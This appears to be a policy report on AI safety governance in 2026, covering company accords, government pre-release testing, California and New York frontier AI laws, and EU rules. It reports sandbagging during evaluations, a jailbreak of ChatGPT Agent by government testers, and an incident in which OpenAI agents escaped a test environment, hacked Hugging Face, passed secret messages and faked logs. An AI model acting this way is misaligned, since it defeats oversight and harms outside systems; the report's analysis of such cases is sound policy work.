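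Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that several of the practices were already in place and that the top labs' guardrails don't always work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. The third layer could therefore change the most for the other two signatories, xAI and Nvidia.

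The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
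| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

By early December, the accord had produced a schedule, but none of the deadlines had arrived. The 2023 commitments never had a schedule. The accord's schedule lets outsiders see by New Year whether six companies have each hired an auditor.

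The auditors' work will be harder to judge. Stan writes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies had also not settled which "key areas" their controls must monitor, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The developers will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives those auditors a reason to be lenient. The same five tasks apply to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues had criticized the 2023 commitments for this kind of uniformity.

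The coding rule gives these entries for the three company promises. None has an enforcer.

| Safeguard | Roles | Highest level | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Adopters and implementers: 16 companies. Trigger: unknown | Published statement | Both | In force |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Originators: ARC Evals, Anthropic. Probable trigger for later adopters: the summit deadline. Adopters: 20 companies. Implementers: the 12 that published | Internal procedure | Catastrophic | In force, with eight companies yet to deliver in December 2025 |
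| White House accord, 2026 | Probable trigger: the security incidents of 2026. Adopters: six companies | Published statement | Catastrophic | Adopted but not yet in effect |

### The antitrust problem

Companies that make joint promises face a legal risk that a company acting alone doesn't. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and customers may see an agreement to slow down for safety as much the same thing. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

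Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Eleven days after the subscribers sued, the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Agreeing on how to test a model is probably much easier to defend than agreeing to delay one, because a test doesn't keep a product off the market. Yet a joint pause is the only kind of pause Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed earlier in the year.

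## What government testing bodies changed

The British and American safety institutes test new models themselves, often before public release, so governments don't have to rely entirely on what companies say about their own models. Institute staff have found flaws that the developers missed, but the institutes can test only what a company agrees to show them.

### How a government test works

A test before release usually goes through six steps:

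1. The developer and the government institute sign an agreement on access and confidentiality.
2. The developer gives the testers a model it has not yet released. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Otherwise a refusal could hide a dangerous ability.
3. The testers measure what the model can do. For cyber risk, they see whether it can find and exploit flaws in practice systems. For biological and chemical risk, they check how well it can plan laboratory work and correct mistakes. They also try to get past the safeguards with jailbreaks.
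4. The testers report privately to the developer.
5. The developer fixes the flaws, adds safeguards or changes nothing.
6. The developer decides whether to release the model.

The testers have no legal power at any of these steps, so a developer can release a model that the testers consider dangerous. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that Britain would need new legislation to compel access. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* had already described statutory powers as on their way.

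A good test result is only moderately reassuring, because models sometimes underperform on purpose during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) says the British institute, which Beaumont directs, has experimented with ways to detect sandbagging. In November 2026 the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

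### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers by the Seoul summit in May 2024, six months after the institute's launch, and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to its *Fourth progress report*. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech, which left it mostly concerned with catastrophic risks.

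The institute also wrote Inspect, free software for running tests on models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Inspect may outlast the institute's other work, because nobody needs a company's permission to use it.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government established within NIST after President Biden's October 2023 order (NIST, 2024). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

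| | British institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Tests | 16 models in the first year, more than 30 by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Agreements with developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, Google DeepMind | OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
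| Power to block a release | None | None |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, is the source of the US figure and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. The test counts aren't comparable because testers can evaluate the same model several times.

The 2024 agreements made part of the White House commitments more specific. The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them to reflect its priorities. The 2026 versions allow testing in classified facilities, where experts from other agencies can take part.

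### Flaws that testers found

In one of the best-documented cases, testers at the US center got past several protections in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. They combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI itself, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

Beaumont reports that the British institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, while testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also say the institute found dozens of flaws in tests before release. British officials say this work has helped companies fix flaws before their models are widely used.

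There is good evidence that government testers found real problems and that companies fixed some of them, but much less public evidence that a particular test changed a particular model before its release. Both the institutes and the companies benefit from success stories. OpenAI's account is fairly convincing because the company admits that government testers broke a product its own staff had tried to secure, though the account also makes OpenAI look quick to respond.

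It is harder to know what would have happened without the testers. The companies' own staff might have found the same flaws a week later, or criminals might have found them first. Governments probably contribute most where they know things that companies don't, such as how foreign intelligence services attack computer networks.

Public proof is rare partly for good reasons. A detailed description of a jailbreak could help people attack other models. Testers also rely on confidential information from companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A less respectable reason is that an institute that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model.

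### Biden's reporting duties

Biden's order of October 2023 didn't rely on companies' goodwill. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. Companies training or planning to train a model above the 10^26 threshold had to tell the Commerce Department:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from interference
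- who held the model weights, and how they protected them from theft
- how the model did in red-teaming tests, and what the company had done to make it safer

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until those were ready, companies had to report any tests they had done on matters such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.

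These duties only required companies to inform the government. The order didn't set a minimum score for models or let officials block a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making companies report every quarter, but it hadn't finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Few released models, if any, had crossed the threshold by then, so the duties probably produced little information. The testing agreements remained in place because they were made with companies and didn't depend on the order.

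### NIST's risk framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before either institute existed. It advises organizations on how to assign responsibility for risks, work out where a system could cause harm, measure that harm, and decide what to do about it. The framework is voluntary and contains no thresholds or bans, so by itself it is only a published statement. NIST added a version for generative AI in July 2024 on the orders of the Biden White House.

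State legislatures gave NIST's AI Risk Management Framework legal weight. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, as originally passed, offered a defense to companies that found and fixed their own violations and followed the framework. A 2025 Texas law offers a similar defense to companies that substantially follow the generative AI version. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take national standards into account, though it doesn't name the framework.

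This approach saves legislators from writing technical rules. It also gives the federal government some influence over state law, because the Colorado and Texas laws both refer to the latest version of NIST's framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. If NIST weakens the framework, companies could find it easier to defend themselves in both states without either legislature voting on a change.

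### How Mythos led to Trump's order

Trump returned to frontier testing after Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, its model for finding flaws, in April 2026. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House was ready to sign an order in late May and had invited leading AI executives. Trump canceled the signing because the order might hurt American competitiveness, then signed a very similar one on June 2.

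Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* presents the order as a response to models like Mythos, and the order's design supports this. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of companies so they could repair their software before attackers found the flaws. The order also relies on early access for "trusted partners", and it created a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws. The law firm DWT notes that the clearinghouse resembles Anthropic's program. But the order never mentions Mythos, so under the coding rule the model is only a probable trigger.

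*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

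Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer far less and still take part. The tests also cover only hacking. Biological and chemical risks remain with the Commerce Department's testing center, which the order doesn't name.

Axios, citing an unnamed source, credits David Sacks with shortening the access period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. Some industry officials wanted an access period of only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

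A comparison of the drafts supports only part of this account. DWT found only one substantive change, the cut from 90 days to 30, while BGR also noted a new consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. The scheme was apparently already voluntary in May, so if Sacks persuaded the others to make it voluntary, he did so before the canceled signing. He was probably responsible for the cut to 30 days.

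### The unpublished testing framework

The agencies finished the framework on time, but the administration didn't publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was complete but gave no details. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, adds that officials were discussing the next steps.

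The administration doesn't appear to have explained why it kept the framework private. The order classified the testing process, which makes sense for the test questions and the threshold. Publishing them could show foreign governments what American agencies look for and let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. It is harder to see why the rules for choosing trusted partners should be secret, since those partners get powerful hacking tools before anyone else.

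The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It suggests that government-funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would leave the test questions secret.

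The coding rule gives these entries. None of the testing schemes has an enforcer.

| Safeguard | Roles | Highest level | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British testing before release | Adopters: UK government, participating developers. Implementer: AI Security Institute | Internal procedure | Catastrophic | In force |
| US testing before release | Adopters: Commerce Department, five developers. Implementer: CAISSI | Internal procedure | Catastrophic | In force |
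| Fixes after government tests | Triggers: findings by both institutes. Adopters and implementers: developers | Working control | Both | Unknown |
| Early access under the June 2026 order | Probable trigger: Mythos Preview. Adopter: President Trump. Implementers: NSA, Treasury, other agencies | Internal procedure | Catastrophic | In force, participation unknown |
| NIST's risk framework | Originator: NIST. Later adopters: state legislatures | Published statement | Both | In force |

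### Pressure from the White House

The government can influence releases even without a licensing system. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. DWT had warned that officials might use early access to win concessions from developers. A company that sells to the government and needs its approval for exports may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

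In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

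The institute regained access to the models after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interprets the reversal as a softer American position on international safety work. Still, a foreign government's request had interrupted the British institute's main job, and Britain had no law it could use to restore access.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the American testing center would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI.

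The Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported on November 8 that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and money.

The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the center. It said Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", commissioned a report on the risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

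There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. The center wasn't very independent before, either. It belongs to a department run by a political appointee. In April 2026 the center got a new director, who was fired within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director.

The bigger problem is that the center has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The British institute is also part of a government, but in December 2025 it published trends from two years of its tests. If a later British report contradicted those findings, outsiders could ask for an explanation, but they have no recent American results for a similar comparison.

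## What US state laws on frontier AI added

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so the only American laws written for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 was the first to take effect. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had tried to pass a much stronger bill a year earlier, and the successive drafts show which safeguards were dropped.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

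Wiener's SB 1047, which passed both chambers in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists what SB 1047 would have required. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model, and cloud firms would have had to assess whether customers planned to train one.

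If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, its developer could owe a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

Much of the industry objected to SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported federal regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched, supported a veto. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". Anthropic instead asked for changes and then concluded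 that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he called for rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

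Newsom's first objection, to the vetoed bill's focus on big developers, also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 has the same compute threshold as that bill, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's experts had warned against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. If the focus on big developers had been his main problem, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The vetoed bill's strict duties and penalties were probably the bigger obstacle.

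### How SB 53 shrank

On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the experts' "trust but verify" report, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The expanded bill relied on disclosure and did not ban the release of dangerous models. Legislators then cut parts of it, mostly in amendments dated September 5, a few weeks before Newsom signed it.

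| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in mid-2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Disclosure only | Disclosure only |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must say whether it can | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | No requirement |
| Size threshold, besides compute | $100 million training cost | $100 million revenue | $500 million revenue for the main duties |
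| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, 30% for repeats | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changes to the definitions | New state board | Attorney general | Legislature, on a state department's advice |

The mid-2025 entries come partly from a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The later amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and stopped cities and counties from writing their own frontier AI rules. They made some types of safety incident reportable only if they caused actual harm.

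According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both tech industry groups, opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. In a joint letter, they thanked Wiener for recent improvements and asked for more, including 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty. They also complained that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error. Winshell (2025) also attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

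That is enough to conclude that the trade groups together helped trigger the cuts, but not to say which group secured which cut. The $1 million maximum and the regular reports to the state survived, although the groups disliked both.

OpenAI (2025) lobbied separately in an August letter to Newsom's administration. It wanted the state to make sure companies followed federal and global safety systems, and it asked the administration to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if California had burdened its aerospace industry with regulations. The signed law lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. This resembles what OpenAI wanted, but it doesn't show that the letter led to the provision.

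Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and told legislators that the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labor unions, children's groups and the University of California also backed it.

### California, New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but asks for faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks, as Kodama and Chen explain.

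| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers, on similar terms |
| Published framework | Required for large developers | Required, in more detail |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who work on safety risks | Employees and contractors, in a 2025 draft |
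| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations, in a 2025 draft |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | State authorities |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes all three laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law's most important provision is outside evaluation, which Illinois legislators kept in their bill after California had dropped it.

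Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired the other two laws. But New York's legislature had passed its own bill before Newsom signed SB 53, so the California law could only have influenced the changes made between that vote and Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in December.

### What the laws added to existing practice

SB 53 requires large AI developers to have safety frameworks, but few of the companies that lacked one were large enough for the requirement to apply. The law's main duties cover companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, all of which had published frameworks before it took effect. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, such as Mistral and Inflection, mostly build smaller models or earn less money. For now, the requirement mainly matters for future large developers that would not otherwise write a framework.

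The more useful additions concern things companies weren't already doing in public:

- Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.
- They can be fined for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether they follow their own frameworks.
- They must give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.
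- If they black out part of a published document, they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

The internal-use summaries are probably the most valuable of these. Companies publish system cards when they release models, but the dangerous events of 2026 mostly involved models they were still testing. The summaries are confidential, though an earlier draft would have required companies to publish the assessments.

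Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's special whistleblower protection. It covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, which leaves out most engineers as well as outside red-teamers and auditors. But Kodama and Chen point out that general California law already protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of a statute, including SB 53. That leaves a smaller gap, which affects people outside the safety team who see a serious danger that breaks no law. Newsom's experts had specifically suggested protecting people in that position.

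New York's law had changed nothing directly by December 2026, because it had not yet taken effect.

### Anthropic's two documents

Two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to serve as its legally binding framework. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The framework also explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

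Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy remains in place as a voluntary policy. Anthropic says it describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes further than the law. California therefore cannot make Anthropic keep a promise that appears only in this policy. Anthropic changed the voluntary policy in February 2026, when it dropped its implied promise to pause.

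A reasonable defense of this arrangement is that if every ambitious promise exposed a company to fines, its lawyers would advise it to promise less, and the public would lose a useful statement of what the company thinks safety requires. But the arrangement also gives companies an easy way to keep their most demanding commitments out of the law's reach. The ban on misleading statements may limit this problem. It covers a developer's management of catastrophic risk in general, so a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy might still be breaking the law.

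### The hack that didn't count

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. KQED reports that they took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. A California official said the event didn't have to be reported, although incident reporting seems designed for events of this kind.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why no report was required. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm, and nobody had died or been injured. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

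When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't clear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet, since the hack did limited financial damage and was far from a mass-casualty event. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold".

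Later that month, METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. According to Mission Local, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case for deception much stronger than when Snow spoke, though the state could still argue that the hack didn't show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

Even a mandatory report might have contained little detail, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena want states to collect reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody gets hurt, and to have the power to demand details afterward. They argue that it makes little sense to require proof of danger first, because a government needs the report to find out whether an incident was dangerous.

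Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He was running for Congress when he said so and had an obvious interest in being right, but his argument has some force because SB 1047's duties began before training and so would have applied to a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thinks mandatory audits could have helped prevent this kind of incident. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the flaw that the agents used, but METR and Redwood did find holes that OpenAI's staff had missed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local they had no regrets, and Khanna said the federal government was the better regulator.

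The hack changed OpenAI's position. In August 2026, the company asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A tougher law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

### A mostly secret enforcement record

No incident report filed under SB 53 appears to be public. Companies may have filed some, because the law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from California's public records rules. The state's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymized totals, so it may show how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

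Legislators also have little information about compliance. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The best-known accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The case depends on disputed wording in OpenAI's framework. The threat of a fine gives companies another reason to keep their rules vague.

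California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. His office has also been building a unit to oversee AI, according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Hu and Dastin, 2026).

States without a frontier AI law could also act. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI about the hack (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office opened an investigation into OpenAI and Sam Altman under ordinary consumer protection law (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's specialized law gave it little obvious advantage in this case.

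### Whether the laws only copy the industry

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Legislators removed nearly everything that would have forced those companies to do more.

Anthropic says that voluntary practices tend to disappear when they become expensive. It argued in December 2025 that the law keeps companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows. The law doesn't stop a company from abandoning a commitment openly.

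xAI's experience shows what binding rules can add. Nobody could punish it for breaking its own limit on lying in August 2025. Since January 2026, a large developer that does the same in its legal framework has risked a fine. A fine of $1 million wouldn't worry such a company much, but a public finding that it broke the law might.

The critics are largely right about the frameworks, which would mostly exist without SB 53. Their criticism applies less to the confidential summaries and the penalties for lying, which companies had not offered voluntarily.

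The law has been less effective at gathering evidence, the purpose Singer, Ziosi and colleagues emphasize. The state learned about the year's most informative incident because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it.

### Auditors and proposals for stronger rules

In 2026 California also adopted two laws on auditing. One of them, SB 813, which had not passed in 2025, lets the state approve "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. Assessment is voluntary (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If someone later sues the developer, a court can treat the assessment as relevant but not conclusive. The criteria for approving these organizations are due by May 1, 2027.

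AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors in California to register from 2029 and sets standards for their independence and reporting. California does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and to consider mandatory verification, auditors working inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The recommendations, which the Governor of California published on November 18, would go further than SB 1047 in some respects:

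- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of letting them write their own.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and release.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

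These proposals do not bind any company yet. Newsom's office says they respond to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited outside systems. That is at least consistent with the veto message, which asked for rules based on evidence. Gillian Hadfield was one of the four outside advisers, and the recommendations would restore her original idea of compulsory outside oversight.

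These are the entries, under the coding rule, for measures that legislators have adopted. The duty to publish a framework already has its own entry among the ideas from researchers.

| Safeguard | Roles | Highest level | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's incident reports | Originators: Newsom's experts. Adopters: California legislature, Newsom. Implementers: developers, Office of Emergency Services. Enforcer: attorney general | Enforceable duty | Catastrophic | In force |
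| SB 53's internal-use summaries | Originator: unknown. Adopters, implementers and enforcer: as for incident reports | Enforceable duty | Catastrophic | In force |
| RAISE Act | Adopters: New York legislature, Hochul. Implementers: developers. Enforcer: New York State | Enforceable duty | Catastrophic | Adopted but not yet in effect |
| SB 813's voluntary assessments | Probable originators: Hadfield and Clark. Adopters: California legislature, Newsom | Published statement | Both | Adopted, with criteria due in May 2027 |
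| AB 1405's register of auditors | Adopters: California legislature, Newsom | Enforceable duty | Both | Adopted, with the register starting in 2029 |

California bills normally take effect the January after they pass, so if an ordinary bill turned the November recommendations into law in 2027, it would take effect in January 2028. Legislators can make a bill take effect sooner, but Moses notes that this requires a two-thirds vote. Any binding requirement would also face the federal task force that President Trump created to challenge state AI laws.

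## What binding AI rules in the EU, China and South Korea added

The EU, China and South Korea have AI laws in force that also cover foreign companies. The EU's AI Act matters most for American developers because they sell in Europe and its fines grow with their revenue.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

For any general-purpose model trained with at least 10^23 operations, the AI Act requires companies to document how the model works and have a copyright policy, as CSIS explains. Above 10^25 operations, companies must also test the model, reduce systemic risks (those that could cause large-scale harm), report serious incidents, and keep the model secure, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can apply the additional duties to a smaller model too. This addresses one of Governor Newsom's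 objections to SB 1047, that small models can also be dangerous.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or impose fines until a year later. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. As that year was ending, the Commission said in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the panel had "recently held its first meeting", so the scientists could hardly have provided a check for most of the year.

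### The Code of Practice

The four duties are vague, so the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write a detailed guide, the Code of Practice, with input from companies, academics and campaigners. They finished it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and regulators assume that a company following the code is complying with the law. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way, and Kodama and Chen warn that it may get more requests for information and for access to its models.

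In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu aren't on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

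The safety chapter applies only to models in the upper tier. It requires a framework much like the ones many companies already had, but goes further in several ways.

| Subject | Usual company practice | Safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Rarely defined | Set in advance, with risks kept below that level |
| Report on a new model | Public system card | Report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market |
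| Outside evaluators | Company decides | Required for new models, with two exceptions |
| Time for evaluators | Company decides | At least 20 business days recommended |
| Security | Company picks its own target | Must cover at least non-state attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out |
| After an incident | Company decides | Updates every four weeks, then a final report with the root cause |
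| Manipulation of people | Rarely covered | One of four risks that every signatory must assess |

The rule on outside evaluators caused a long argument. According to CSIS, industry thought it went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The final text lets a company skip the evaluators if its model is about as safe as an existing one, or if it can't find qualified people after a reasonable effort. Both exceptions rely heavily on the company's judgment. By contrast, California and New York removed the requirement from their laws entirely.

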